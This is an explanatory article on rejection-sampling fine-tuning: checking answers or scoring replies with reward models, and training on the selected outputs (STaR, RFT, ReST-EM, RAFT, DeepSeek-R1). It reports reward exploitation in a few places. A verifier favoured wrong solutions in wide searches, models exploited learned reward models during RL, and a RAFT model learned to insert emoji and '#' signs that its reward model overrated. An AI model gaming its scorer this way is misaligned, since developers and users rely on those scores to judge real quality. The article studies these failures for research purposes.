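# Rejection sampling with correctness checks and with learned reward models

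## Sampling, scoring and training on the best outputs

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is a way to improve a language model by training it on a selection of its own outputs. Developers draw several outputs for each prompt, score them and train the model on those that score well. In mathematics and programming, the scorer is usually a program that checks the answer. In open-ended chat, it is usually a second model trained on human or AI judgements to estimate how good a reply is. The method remains in use. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, describes rejection sampling on logic problems with checkable answers.

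A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until the output ends, so two runs on the same prompt can give different outputs. The temperature setting controls how much they differ. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, and at higher temperatures it draws less probable tokens more often. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used temperature zero to get a single answer to each problem and 0.7 to get a hundred varied ones. Choosing among outputs helps only if they differ. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each try, ten samples will contain at least one solution about 65% of the time. The pass rate is the share of samples on a prompt that a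 checker accepts.

Supervised fine-tuning is further training on pairs of a prompt and an example response. It adjusts the model's parameters to make each token of the response more probable given the prompt and the preceding tokens, by minimising −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), where x is the prompt and yₜ is the t-th token of the response. This loss does not measure the quality of the response, so the model is trained to imitate wrong solutions in the training set as well as right ones. The result therefore depends heavily on which responses are selected.

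### The common cycle

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, calls rejection sampling one of the "most widely used yet least documented methods" in its area. His account concerns reward models, but with an answer checker in their place the same steps describe the mathematical version:

1. Choose the prompts. The simplest choice is to reuse those of an earlier fine-tuning stage, at some risk of overfitting.
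2. Draw n outputs for each prompt from the current model.
3. Score every output and select some of them.
4. Fine-tune the model on the selected outputs with the ordinary supervised loss.

Developers may then return to step 2 with the improved model. This repetition is called expert iteration. In *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025), Yao, Hao and colleagues trace it to reinforcement-learning work from 2017. STaR and ReST-EM are well-known versions for problems with checkable answers.

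Step 3 can use quite different rules. Filtering keeps every output that passes a yes-or-no test, regardless of the other outputs. Best-of-n selection keeps the highest-scoring of the n outputs to a prompt, even if all of them are poor. A third rule ranks the outputs to all prompts together and keeps the top ones. In Lambert's example with five prompts and four outputs each, taking the best output per prompt includes one that scored only 0.6, while taking the best five overall keeps two outputs for one prompt and none for another.

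In practice, pipelines often combine these rules. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026) reports filtering and then ranking attempts by an agent that answers weather questions by writing and running code. The filter kept only attempts that earned full credit, called the required tool and gave a final answer in valid form. The developers then kept at most two of these per question, preferring fewer execution errors, then fewer turns, then shorter responses, so the training set was selected for brevity as well as correctness. A model with 4 billion parameters earned full credit with the required tool in 31.7% of its attempts, and one with 27 billion did so in 55.0%.

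Selection also reduces the number of prompts represented in the training data. In *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026), a study of recommendation, the model produced eight responses to each prompt and the developers kept the first acceptable one, if there was one. For the smaller of two models, only 32.33% of prompts yielded a training example. Yao and colleagues point out that when the number of samples n is the same for every prompt, the accepted samples come disproportionately from prompts that are already easy for the model.

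Two related methods use the same scorers but update the model differently. Preference optimization trains on pairs of responses and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. Online reinforcement learning (RL) draws fresh outputs from the model as it changes and uses their scores, including low ones, to set the direction of each update. In a single round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model that produces the samples stays frozen, and rejected outputs are left out of training. The distinction from RL is not always sharp, since Yao and colleagues note that iterated filtering amounts to a simple RL algorithm with rewards of 1 and 0. But a result obtained with online RL may not hold for a single round of selection, because the model can't adapt to the scorer and then produce new samples.

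### Two scorers at work

A model might be given this arithmetic problem: "A shop sells pens in boxes of 12. Priya buys four boxes and gives away nine pens. How many pens does she have left?" A programmatic verifier, a program that accepts or rejects outputs, compares the last number in the output with the correct answer, 39. Four samples might be scored as follows.

| Output | Verdict | What the output is |
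|---|---|---|
| 4 × 12 = 48; 48 − 9 = 39 | accept | correct |
| 4 × 12 = 48; 48 + 9 = 57 | reject | wrong |
| 4 × 12 = 47; 47 − 9 = 39 | accept | right answer from two slips that cancel |
| "She has thirty-nine pens left." | reject | correct, but with no digits for the program to find |

Filtering would put two of these outputs into the training set, and one of the two teaches bad arithmetic.

Suppose someone asks how to tell a flatmate that they are moving out. The model writes four replies, and a reward model, trained on people's or an AI's choices between pairs of responses, scores them 1.2, 0.4, 2.1 and −0.3. Best-of-n selection keeps the reply that scored 2.1. The scores only rank the replies, and no threshold marks a reply as correct.

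A language-model judge can compare an answer with a reference or grade a reply without one, depending on how developers prompt or train it. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), for instance, a small language model receives the question, the reference answer and the answer being checked, and replies yes or no. It serves as a correctness check, but it makes the kinds of errors language models make.

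### What counts as an error

A false positive is an incorrect output that the scorer accepts, and a false negative is a correct output that it rejects. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies mostly on online RL, add that what counts as "correct" depends on what the designer decides to require. Accepting the solution in the table whose two mistakes cancel out is a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning, but not if only the final answer matters.

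There are two kinds of false positive. An answer-level false positive is a wrong final answer or program that passes the check, for example because the answer key contains a mistake or because no test tried a sorting program on an empty list. A reasoning-level false positive has the right final answer but faulty reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had human annotators look for the reasoning-level kind and sorted the faults into jumps in reasoning, logical errors, calculation errors and conceptual errors. The annotators were allowed to ignore small slips that did not affect the answer. Faulty reasoning matters in fine-tuning even where users read only the answer, because the supervised loss covers every token of the solution.

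*Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports flawed reasoning in 26.28% of the correct responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematical model. This figure is a rough estimate, because the grader was another language model, Claude, and Wang and colleagues found that the models they tested, including GPT-4o, spotted such flaws poorly compared with human annotators. Stronger models have the problem too. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a test on 32 questions that a baseline model had only ever answered correctly by faulty reasoning. The share of false positives was 4 in 29 for GPT-5-thinking and 12 in 25 for o4-mini. The researchers picked the questions for this difficulty, so the shares will be lower on ordinary problems.

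Precision, the share of accepted outputs that are correct, matters most for a training set. It is easy to confuse with the false-positive rate, a term that papers define differently. Gupta and Joshi use it for the share of incorrect outputs that the verifier accepts. Wang and colleagues use it for the share of accepted outputs that have faulty reasoning, which is one minus precision. These two rates can differ greatly. If only 1% of the samples are correct, a checker that accepts all of them and just 1% of the incorrect ones still produces a training set that is about half wrong.

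Chat has no exact equivalent of an answer key. Several quite different replies to the flatmate question may be good, and one person may find a reply tactful that another finds evasive, so people have to judge the replies instead. For *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese-language reward models, human annotators marked whether each of 32 sampled replies was better than a fixed baseline reply. A selection error in chat then means that the intended readers find the chosen response no better than one picked at random from the same samples. A single bad pick proves little, so selection has to be assessed over many prompts.

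Lambert's teaching code includes this comparison, pairing each training run on reward-selected outputs with a run on randomly selected ones. If the reward-selected run does not perform better, either the reward model or the samples gave no useful signal. The code uses GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that Cobbe and colleagues published, so the two runs can be compared by checking answers against a key.

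It is harder to establish how well reward models do by this standard. In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model that agreed with the human choice on 73.23% of validation pairs for summaries and 69.75% for assistant dialogues, against 50% for a coin toss. Part of the shortfall may be due to disagreement among the people themselves. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test suite for reward models, reports a correlation of 0.87 between reward models' scores on the suite and their results in best-of-n selection. The tasks it names for that comparison, such as school maths, coding and factual questions, have checkable answers, so the correlation is weaker evidence about tasks without them, such as advice to a flatmate.

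### Two names with two meanings

In statistics, rejection sampling is a method for drawing from a target distribution q that one cannot sample directly. One draws x from an easier distribution p and accepts it with probability q(x) / (M·p(x)), where M is a constant large enough to keep this probability from exceeding 1. The accepted draws follow q exactly. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this method and warns that many papers on language models use its name for best-of-n selection, which can differ from it.

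Filtering by final answer fits the statistical definition of rejection sampling, as Yao and colleagues show. Let p be the model's distribution over solutions to a problem, q the same distribution restricted to solutions with the right answer, and Z the probability that a sample has the right answer. Then q(x)/p(x) equals 1/Z for solutions with the right answer and 0 for all others. Setting M = 1/Z makes the acceptance probability either 1 or 0, so the procedure keeps every solution with the right answer and rejects the rest. If the checker accepts some wrong answers, the samples are still exact, but they come from a distribution that includes those wrong answers in proportion to how often the model writes them.

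Best-of-n selection needs a different target distribution. Liu and colleagues use one proportional to p(y)·exp(r(y)/β), where r(y) is the reward model's score for a response y, and a larger β means relying less on that score. Each response is then accepted with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest score among the candidates. With β = 0.5, the value they used, the flatmate reply that scored 1.2 would be accepted about 17% of the time when the highest score is 2.1. A large β accepts nearly every response, but as β shrinks to zero, only the top-scoring response is accepted, which is best-of-n selection. Liu and colleagues argue that this relies too heavily on the reward model. Their method, which uses the accepted samples for preference optimization, keeps some lower-scoring responses.

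Papers often ignore the distinctions between these terms. The survey *LLM Post-Training* (2025) treats best-of-n and rejection sampling as one technique. *Aryabhata* (2025), on a model for an Indian engineering entrance exam, describes "best-of-4 rejection sampling", but its developers used filtering, keeping all of the four solutions whose answers matched the key. The name of a method seldom reveals the selection rule, so one has to read how the developers chose outputs.

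The term "verifier" is also ambiguous. Many recent papers on RL with verifiable rewards use it to mean a program. Cobbe and colleagues used it to mean a trained model that reads a problem and a candidate solution and outputs the probability that the solution is correct. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled them by final answer alone and trained the verifier on the labels. The verifier therefore learned from an answer key, which a reward model for chat cannot do. At test time it had no key and could only estimate whether a solution was correct. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) uses "verifier" for both hand-written rules and trained models.

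### Where a failure comes from

The experiment by Cobbe and colleagues also contains an early case of reward exploitation, in which scores rise because of the scorer's errors and not because the outputs are better. It occurred even though they used the verifier only to pick one solution from many and did not fine-tune the model on the selected solutions. Accuracy rose as the number of candidates grew to 400 and fell beyond that. They suggest that a wider search finds incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.

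The selection rule can lower precision even when the scorer stays the same. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), on iterated preference optimization in mathematics, proves that the more attempts a problem takes to yield its first accepted solution, the more likely that solution is to be a false positive. Drawing more samples on hard problems adds these late-accepted solutions. Fine-tuning can then compound the error, because a model trained on a faulty solution may produce more like it in the next round.

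A failure can thus come from the scorer, from the selection rule or from training a model on its own outputs. Missing test cases are a problem specific to programs, and a bias toward long replies is specific to some reward models. There is no obvious reason why the effects of picking the top of a large sample, or of training a model on its own mistakes, would be limited to one setting. Which source causes each failure, and which failures carry over from checked answers to scored conversation?

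## Selecting solutions with a correctness check

An answer key or a set of tests makes scoring a yes-or-no decision. Developers still have to choose how many solutions to sample and at what temperature, how many accepted ones to keep for each problem, which model to fine-tune in the next round, and what to do with problems the model never solves. Three methods from 2022 and 2023 differ in these choices, and later work still builds on them.

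### STaR: one attempt per problem

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, wanted a model to learn step-by-step reasoning without a large collection of human-written reasoning to imitate. They started from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and from questions that came with final answers but no worked solutions. A handful of worked examples in the prompt (ten, for most tasks) demonstrated the format. Each round had four steps:

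1. The model writes reasoning and an answer for every question at temperature zero, so each question gets a single attempt.
2. A program keeps the attempts whose final answer matches the key.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the researchers add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint, and the model writes reasoning towards it. The program keeps this reasoning if it ends in the right answer.
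4. The researchers remove the hints and fine-tune the original GPT-J on everything the program kept.

The fine-tuned model then makes the attempts for the next round, and the rounds continue until accuracy stops rising.

The third step is rationalization. Without it, questions that the model fails contribute nothing to training, and progress ends when the model stops solving new ones. In one worked example, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and a hint marks "grocery cart" as the correct answer. The reasoning given is that the answer should be a place where groceries go before checkout. The training example leaves out the hint, so fine-tuning teaches the model to produce such reasoning from the question alone.

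An ordinary attempt samples reasoning r from p(r | x), the model's distribution given the question x. Rationalization samples from p(r | x, y), where y is the correct answer, so it produces reasoning that the model would seldom write unaided. It also weakens the correctness check, because a matching answer is some evidence of sound reasoning when the model had to find the answer, but much less when the answer was in the prompt.

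Rationalization helped most with arithmetic. GPT-J initially got fewer than 1% of two-digit additions right, and one round with rationalization raised this to 32%. After 16 rounds, accuracy on sums of one to five digits was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 examples without written working. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, STaR scored 68.8% without rationalization and 72.5% with it. GPT-J scored 60.0% when fine-tuned to answer directly, and GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, scored 73.0%. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, rationalization raised accuracy only from 10.1% to 10.7%. It supplied accepted solutions for just 0.5% of the training problems, so even when given the answer, GPT-J rarely wrote a solution that ended with it.

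The CommonsenseQA result should be read cautiously because each question has five options, so a random guess passes the filter one time in five, whatever reasoning comes before it. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that this problem would be worse for yes-or-no questions, and they leave open how to filter out bad reasoning there. They asked 20 crowdworkers to rank explanations for questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training, and the crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's explanation above the original one. This small test suggests that training did not make the explanations less convincing, though a convincing explanation can still be wrong.

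### RFT: many samples, one round

*Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) uses the name rejection-sampling fine-tuning, or RFT, for a recipe with a single round. The researchers first fine-tuned LLaMA models on the human-written solutions to GSM8K's 7,473 training problems. Each fine-tuned model then wrote 100 solutions to each problem, instead of just one, at temperature 0.7.

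A program discarded solutions with the wrong final answer. It also ran the written calculations in Python and discarded solutions with arithmetic errors. This second check would catch the pen-shop solution whose two errors cancel, because it contains the false equation 4 × 12 = 47, but would miss a solution that uses the wrong calculation, computes it correctly, and reaches the right answer by luck.

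Next, the program removed near-duplicates by reducing each solution to its list of equations and keeping one solution per distinct list. It treated 3 + 4 = 7 and 4 + 3 = 7 as different because the researchers wanted the model to learn that the order can change. Finally, they added the remaining solutions to the human-written ones and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the combined set.

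The LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters (7B) averaged 53.3 correct solutions per problem, but only 5.25 of them were distinct. Training on all the correct solutions took much longer than training on only the distinct ones and gave about the same accuracy, slightly lower for three of four models. More sampling brought diminishing returns. Three samples per problem yielded 1.44 distinct solutions and raised accuracy about 2 points over ordinary fine-tuning, while a hundred samples raised the 7B model's accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%.

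The 33B model gained nothing (54.6% before, 54.5% after), even though 88.7 of its 100 samples per problem were correct. Those correct samples contained an average of only 2.78 distinct solutions per problem. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model had overfitted the training problems and had trouble producing new solutions. A training set can therefore be poor even when the pass rate is high. When they pooled samples from four 7B and 13B models, the number of distinct solutions per problem rose to 12.84, and the 7B model trained on the pool reached 49.3%. The 33B model also improved, to 57.9%, on a slightly larger pool that included its own samples, which suggests that it had failed earlier because of the samples it had produced. A 65B model did not benefit from the pooled data.

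### ReST-EM: repeated rounds

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) combined temperature sampling with repeated rounds. They derived their method, ReST-EM, from expectation-maximization, a standard statistical procedure for fitting a model when some of the data is unobserved. Here the solutions are unobserved, since the dataset supplies only problems and a way to check answers.

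Let p(y | x) be the model's probability of writing solution y to problem x, and let r(x, y) be 1 if the checker accepts y and 0 if it does not. The pass rate is then Z(x) = Σ p(y | x) · r(x, y), summed over all possible solutions. Training should raise log Z(x), but nobody can compute a sum over every possible text. Expectation-maximization works instead with a lower bound, which holds for any distribution q over solutions:

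log Z(x) ≥ E_q[log r(x, y)] − KL(q ‖ p)

The first term is the average of log r over solutions drawn from q. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p and equals zero when they match. Two alternating steps raise the bound.

The E-step keeps the model fixed and looks for the best q. Since log r is 0 for accepted solutions and minus infinity for rejected ones, q must give rejected solutions no probability at all. Among the distributions that satisfy this, the one closest to the model is

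q(y | x) = p(y | x) · r(x, y) / Z(x)

This is the model's own distribution restricted to accepted outputs, the same target that filtering samples from under the statistical definition of rejection sampling.

The M-step keeps q fixed and changes the model to bring p closer to q. Minimising KL(q ‖ p) over the model's parameters is the same as maximising the average of log p(y | x) over accepted solutions, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

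Suppose a model solves a problem validly in 30% of its attempts, reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning in 10%, and gets it wrong in 60%. Selecting the attempts with the right answer gives a training target of 75% valid solutions and 25% faulty ones. This removes the wrong answers but keeps the ratio of valid to faulty solutions at three to one.

The derivation also shows that if both steps are exact, the average of log Z(x) over the training problems cannot fall from one round to the next. This guarantee does not cover new problems, and because Z is the rate at which the checker accepts solutions, it does not ensure that accepted solutions are valid. In practice, the steps are not exact, because training uses a limited number of samples and a model that cannot match q perfectly.

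Singh and colleagues tested the method on Google's PaLM 2 models with two datasets, MATH and APPS. MATH consists of competition problems, 7,500 of them for training, and a program compares each final answer with the answer key. From APPS they used the 2,342 introductory programming problems in the training set, where a solution has to pass test cases. In each round, the model wrote 32 solutions per MATH problem or 64 per APPS problem at temperature 0.7. The researchers kept at most 10 accepted solutions per problem and fine-tuned the original base model each time rather than the model from the previous round.

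ReST-EM raised accuracy on MATH test problems by 5.94 points for the small PaLM 2-S and 6.34 for the large PaLM 2-L. On APPS, the gains were 5.6 points for PaLM 2-S*, a small model for code, and 6.4 for PaLM 2-L. The larger model still benefited, whereas in the experiments by Yuan and colleagues the benefit disappeared in the larger model. This may be because ReST-EM begins by sampling from a model that has not been fine-tuned on solutions to the training problems, so the model has had less opportunity to memorise them.

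To test whether repetition helps, the researchers compared several rounds with one round that used three times as many solutions per problem. PaLM 2-L reached 40.3% on MATH after the single large round, 41% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. These results favour repetition, but even the three-round lead of 1.6 points is modest. In another experiment, accuracy dropped slightly when the researchers increased the number of training questions from 2,000 to 4,000. They suggest that variation between fine-tuning runs may explain the drop, but they lacked the resources to repeat the runs.

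On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round. Test accuracy fell in the second, while accuracy on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, because their APPS training set is about a third the size of their MATH training set. The curves fit that explanation, but they would also fit a model that had learned to pass weak tests on the training problems.

The researchers also took about 5,000 MATH questions that the model had solved at least once, and trained one model on a human-written solution to each question and another on a randomly chosen accepted solution. The accepted solutions gave better results, perhaps because they were closer to what the model would write anyway. PaLM 2-S also improved more when trained on PaLM 2-L's accepted solutions than on its own, probably because the larger model had solved more of the questions. Choosing the most common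 answer among 64 samples gave 48.82% accuracy on MATH after ReST-EM, compared with 44.02% for the base model. The researchers found no major decline on Big-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks outside the training data.

### Temperature, caps, restarts and unsolved problems

| Choice | STaR | RFT | ReST-EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples per problem and round | 1 | 100 | 32 (MATH) or 64 (APPS) |
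| Temperature | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Kept per problem | at most 1 | one per distinct list of equations | at most 10 |
| Rounds | until accuracy levels off | 1 | several |
| Model fine-tuned each time | original | original | original |
| Unsolved problems | rationalization | human-written solution stays in the data | left out |

The results on temperature seem to conflict. Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 as an alternative to rationalization, but the resulting models did worse than those trained on single greedy attempts. Higher temperatures produced more right answers from wrong reasoning, and in arithmetic the written working became meaningless. Yet RFT and ReST-EM both succeeded at 0.7. Much of the difference may come from the starting models. The models that Yuan and colleagues sampled from solved between 36% and 55% of GSM8K test problems, whereas GPT-J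 solved only 3.1% before training. When sound solutions are that rare, lucky right answers can make up a large share of the solutions that pass the check. Yuan and colleagues also used the Python check to remove solutions with false arithmetic.

In *B-STAR*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for the best temperature at each stage of training. They trained on selected solutions with the supervised loss, in short rounds of 500 steps, which brings the method close to online RL. The filter combined the answer key with a reward model that scored each reasoning step. Before each round, they picked the settings that best balanced the number of distinct correct solutions per problem against the share of selected solutions that were correct. The chosen temperature began at 0.5 and later settled mostly around 1.1. A weak model needs a low temperature to get anything right, but as it improves,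 it has more trouble producing varied solutions. Adjusting only the temperature raised accuracy from 46.8% to 53.1% on GSM8K and from 23.2% to 25.0% on MATH. Zeng and colleagues counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right, so their measure could not detect the faulty reasoning that Zelikman and colleagues had attributed to higher temperatures.

Capping the number of accepted solutions per problem reduces an imbalance between easy and hard problems. In the derivation of ReST-EM, the exact target q is divided by Z(x), which gives each solvable problem the same total weight. The training objective that Singh and colleagues use omits this division, so a problem with a 90% pass rate counts nine times as much as one with a 10% pass rate. With 32 samples each, the two problems would yield about 29 and 3 accepted solutions, which the cap of 10 reduces to 10 and 3. Removing duplicate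 solutions, as RFT does, also limits the weight of easy problems.

All three methods restart from the original model each time they fine-tune. Zelikman and colleagues did this to avoid overfitting. Singh and colleagues tested the choice on code with PaLM 2-S*. Restarting and continuing from the last round gave similar accuracy on APPS, but restarting did substantially better on HumanEval, a set of programming problems outside the training data. Zeng and colleagues object that restarting every time doesn't scale to large datasets, particularly when new data keep arriving. Their own comparisons are mixed. With Mistral-7B and only an answer check, continuing scored 24.2% on MATH and restarting scored 22.8%. With Llama-3.1-8B and the reward model added, restarting scored higher on both MATH (28.2% to 27.2%) and GSM8K (60.2% to 55.3%). The evidence therefore favors restarting when performance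 on other tasks matters, but neither choice is clearly better on the training task itself. Both also lose diversity over rounds, which Zeng and colleagues consider a main reason such methods level off after three to five rounds.

Unsolved problems remain the hardest case. RFT can use human-written solutions for them, but only where these exist. ReST-EM leaves them out until the model solves them in a later round, and the comparison on about 5,000 of the 7,500 MATH questions gives an idea of how many problems this can exclude. Singh and colleagues rejected rationalization after preliminary experiments in which it substantially increased the number of correct answers with wrong reasoning. *EpiCaR* (2026), a study of how well models estimate their chance of being wrong, still uses STaR with rationalization as its main iterative baseline.

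### Selection before and after reinforcement learning

Newer pipelines often use rejection sampling as one stage among several. *Zephyrus-R1*, from October 2026, used it to train a weather agent before online RL. The base models attempted each question eight times at temperature 0.8. A numerical answer earned full credit if its error was at most 1%. An error of up to 5% earned half credit, which counted in online RL but was not enough to pass the filter. The filter also required a tool call, which excluded lucky guesses made without looking at the data. Attempts in which the agent made a coding error and fixed it could still pass.

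Each model made about 5,680 attempts, eight at each of 710 questions. The smaller model succeeded 1,801 times and the larger one 3,125 times. The researchers kept at most two successes per question, which limited each training set to 1,420 attempts and excluded more than half of the larger model's successes. They then compared rejection sampling, online RL, and the two in sequence on 125 held-out questions. The scores are averages that include partial credit.

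| Training | 4B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.648 |
| Rejection sampling | 0.498 | 0.675 |
| Online RL | 0.572 | 0.687 |
| Rejection sampling, then online RL | 0.521 | 0.708 |

Rejection sampling improved both models, but online RL alone improved them more. Online RL used about 2,800 attempts, half as many as rejection sampling, and could also learn from partial credit and failures. Starting RL from the rejection-sampled model helped the 27B model but hurt the 4B model. These differences are uncertain because the researchers trained each configuration once and used the same 125 questions to choose the best checkpoints.

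*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model, using rejection sampling between two stages of online RL. The developers first fine-tuned the model on several thousand example conversations, then used RL to develop its reasoning. Near the end of this first RL stage, they sampled outputs from the improved model, selected among them and used the selected outputs for another round of supervised fine-tuning. Much of the improvement in the solutions came from RL, and selection turned them into a dataset. In a related experiment, DeepSeek used online RL alone, with rewards for correct answers and the required format, and raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%.

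For reasoning problems, DeepSeek bases its RL rewards on answer keys and predefined tests. It avoided learned reward models for these problems because it had seen models exploit them during large-scale online RL.

According to Lambert, the selected dataset held about 800,000 samples. Roughly three quarters were reasoning problems. The rest were general queries, which the developers included to also improve the model at tasks such as writing, where there is usually no answer key to check responses against. Lambert also reports that Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B followed a similar sequence of stages.

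## Selecting chat responses with a reward model

Some requests, such as the one about the flatmate, have no answer key, so developers can use a reward model to rank the sampled responses. Sampling and fine-tuning work as they do with an answer check, but developers first have to train the reward model and then decide how to use its scores to select responses.

### Learning a score from pairs

Training a reward model begins with comparisons between responses. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open chat models, annotators wrote a prompt, read two responses and chose the better one. Meta sampled the responses from two variants of its model and varied the temperature to make them differ. It collected over a million comparisons this way.

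The reward model itself is usually a language model with a new final layer. Instead of a probability for each possible next token, this layer outputs a single number at the end of the response. Developers then train the network to give chosen responses higher scores than rejected ones. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of his course on the subject, derives the loss from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired comparisons. If r(x, a) is the score of response a to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers a to b is

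P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, a) − r(x, b))))

and the loss for a pair in which the annotator chose a is −log P.

Two of the flatmate replies scored 2.1 and 1.2. The difference of 0.9 gives a 71% probability that a person prefers the first. If the annotator chose the first, the loss is 0.34, and training widens the gap a little. If the annotator chose the second, which had a predicted probability of only 29%, the loss is 1.24, and training narrows the gap with a correction about two and a half times as strong.

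Only the difference enters the formula, so scores of 102.1 and 101.2 would give the same probability and the same loss. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the added constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Adding 3 to the score of every response to one prompt and subtracting 3 for another would not change the loss on any training pair. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, call comparing scores across prompts "meaningless". They trained two reward models of different sizes on the same comparisons, and had to subtract 4.82 from one model's scores and 14.4 from the other's to bring the starting model's average score to about zero.

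A reward model's scores can be comparable across prompts, because the same network scores the responses to every prompt and can learn signs of quality that hold for many of them. The loss does not guarantee this, so developers have to check the scores against human ratings. Meta had three annotators rate responses on a seven-point scale and found that its reward models' scores matched the ratings well overall. In a later stage of online RL, it used a fixed cutoff on its safety scores. On test data, 89% of the responses that this cutoff flagged were unsafe, but it flagged only 55% of the unsafe responses.

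Meta's annotators also recorded how much better the chosen response was, and *Llama 2* describes a loss that subtracts a margin from the score difference, with a larger margin for stronger preferences. With a margin of 1, the difference of 0.9 counts as −0.1, and the loss rises from 0.34 to 0.74. The margin makes the size of a score gap more meaningful, but still only between responses to the same prompt. Lambert notes that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less at larger scale.

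### Two ways to choose from the scores

Once the reward model has scored the samples, developers can select the highest-scoring response to each prompt or the highest-scoring responses across all prompts. The table shows invented scores for four responses to each of three prompts. The training set has room for three responses.

| Prompt | Scores of the four responses | Kept: best per prompt | Kept: best three overall |
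|---|---|---|---|
| Tell a flatmate that you are moving out | 1.2, 0.4, 2.1, −0.3 | 2.1 | none |
| Thank a colleague for covering a shift | 3.4, 2.6, 3.0, 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.4, 3.0, 2.9 |
| Write a rhyming poem about a lost cat | −1.5, −0.2, −2.4, −0.9 | −0.2 | none |

The first rule selects one example of each task. The second selects three thank-you notes, because even the worst thank-you note scores higher than the best message to the flatmate. Thank-you notes may be easier to write well, or the reward model may give higher scores to any response to that prompt. Subtracting 2.5 from every thank-you score would not change how well the reward model fits its training comparisons, but the top three overall would then be two messages to the flatmate and one thank-you note. The first rule would still select the same responses.

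Dong and colleagues tested this advantage by adding errors to the scores. In one test, they left the scores unchanged for about four fifths of the prompts. For each remaining prompt, they shifted all the scores by the same amount and added random noise. Training on the best response per prompt worked about as well as without the errors. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used online RL algorithm, learned more slowly with noisy scores and ended with a lower true reward.

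Choosing per prompt keeps the poem that scored −0.2 even if no one would want to read it. Ranking all the responses together would exclude it and could also require fewer samples. Dong and colleagues describe a version that draws one response per prompt and keeps only the highest-scoring fraction of all the responses. They recommend it only where scores are comparable across prompts.

Developers must also decide how many responses to draw. Dong and colleagues give a bound under which, if the scores lie within a range of width B, the average score of the best of K responses exceeds the ordinary average by at most B·√(log K / 2). Quadrupling K from 8 to 32 raises this limit by only 29%. In their experiments, the trained model's average reward was 2.18 with 8 responses per prompt, 2.25 with 16 and 2.33 with 32. Drawing more responses also moves the selected ones further from what the model usually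 writes.

A higher temperature makes the samples more varied but can lower their quality. With 8 responses per prompt, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 cut the average best score at the start of training from 3.41 to 2.48. The final model's reward hardly changed (2.20 and 2.14), and its vocabulary was more varied. The best temperature also changes during training. For a model that had already gone through several rounds, Meta found that temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3 gave the highest best scores. Zeng and colleagues also saw the best temperature rise during training when they selected mathematical solutions.

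### Rounds of selection

RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) selects the highest-scoring response to each prompt over repeated short rounds. Dong and colleagues began with LLaMA-7B, which they had fine-tuned on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons between assistant replies. Their reward model agreed with the human choice on about 75% of held-out pairs. In each round, the current model generated up to 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned that model on the selected responses. They used the fine-tuned model to start the next round, whereas STaR and ReST-EM go back to the original model. With 16 or 32 responses per prompt, the reward levelled off after 10 to 12 rounds.

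The average score on held-out prompts rose from 0.77 to 2.29, above the 1.87 average for the responses that people had preferred in the dataset. This does not show that the model now wrote better replies than those, because the reward model that scored them had also selected the training data. Dong and colleagues therefore asked seven people to compare outputs on 100 prompts without knowing which model had written them. RAFT won 66 comparisons against a model trained with PPO, lost 14 and tied 20. Against a second PPO model, with a weaker penalty for departing from the starting model, it won 44 and lost 32. The comparison was uneven because memory limits meant that PPO updated only a small set of added parameters, while RAFT updated the whole model.

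In an earlier version of the experiment, the reward model gave undeservedly high scores to responses containing emoji and the # sign. The language model soon began inserting both at random positions. Dong and colleagues noticed because the selected responses quickly became less diverse, and they cleaned or deleted the affected ones before fine-tuning. Rejection sampling makes this kind of repair easy, since it produces a dataset that people can inspect before training.

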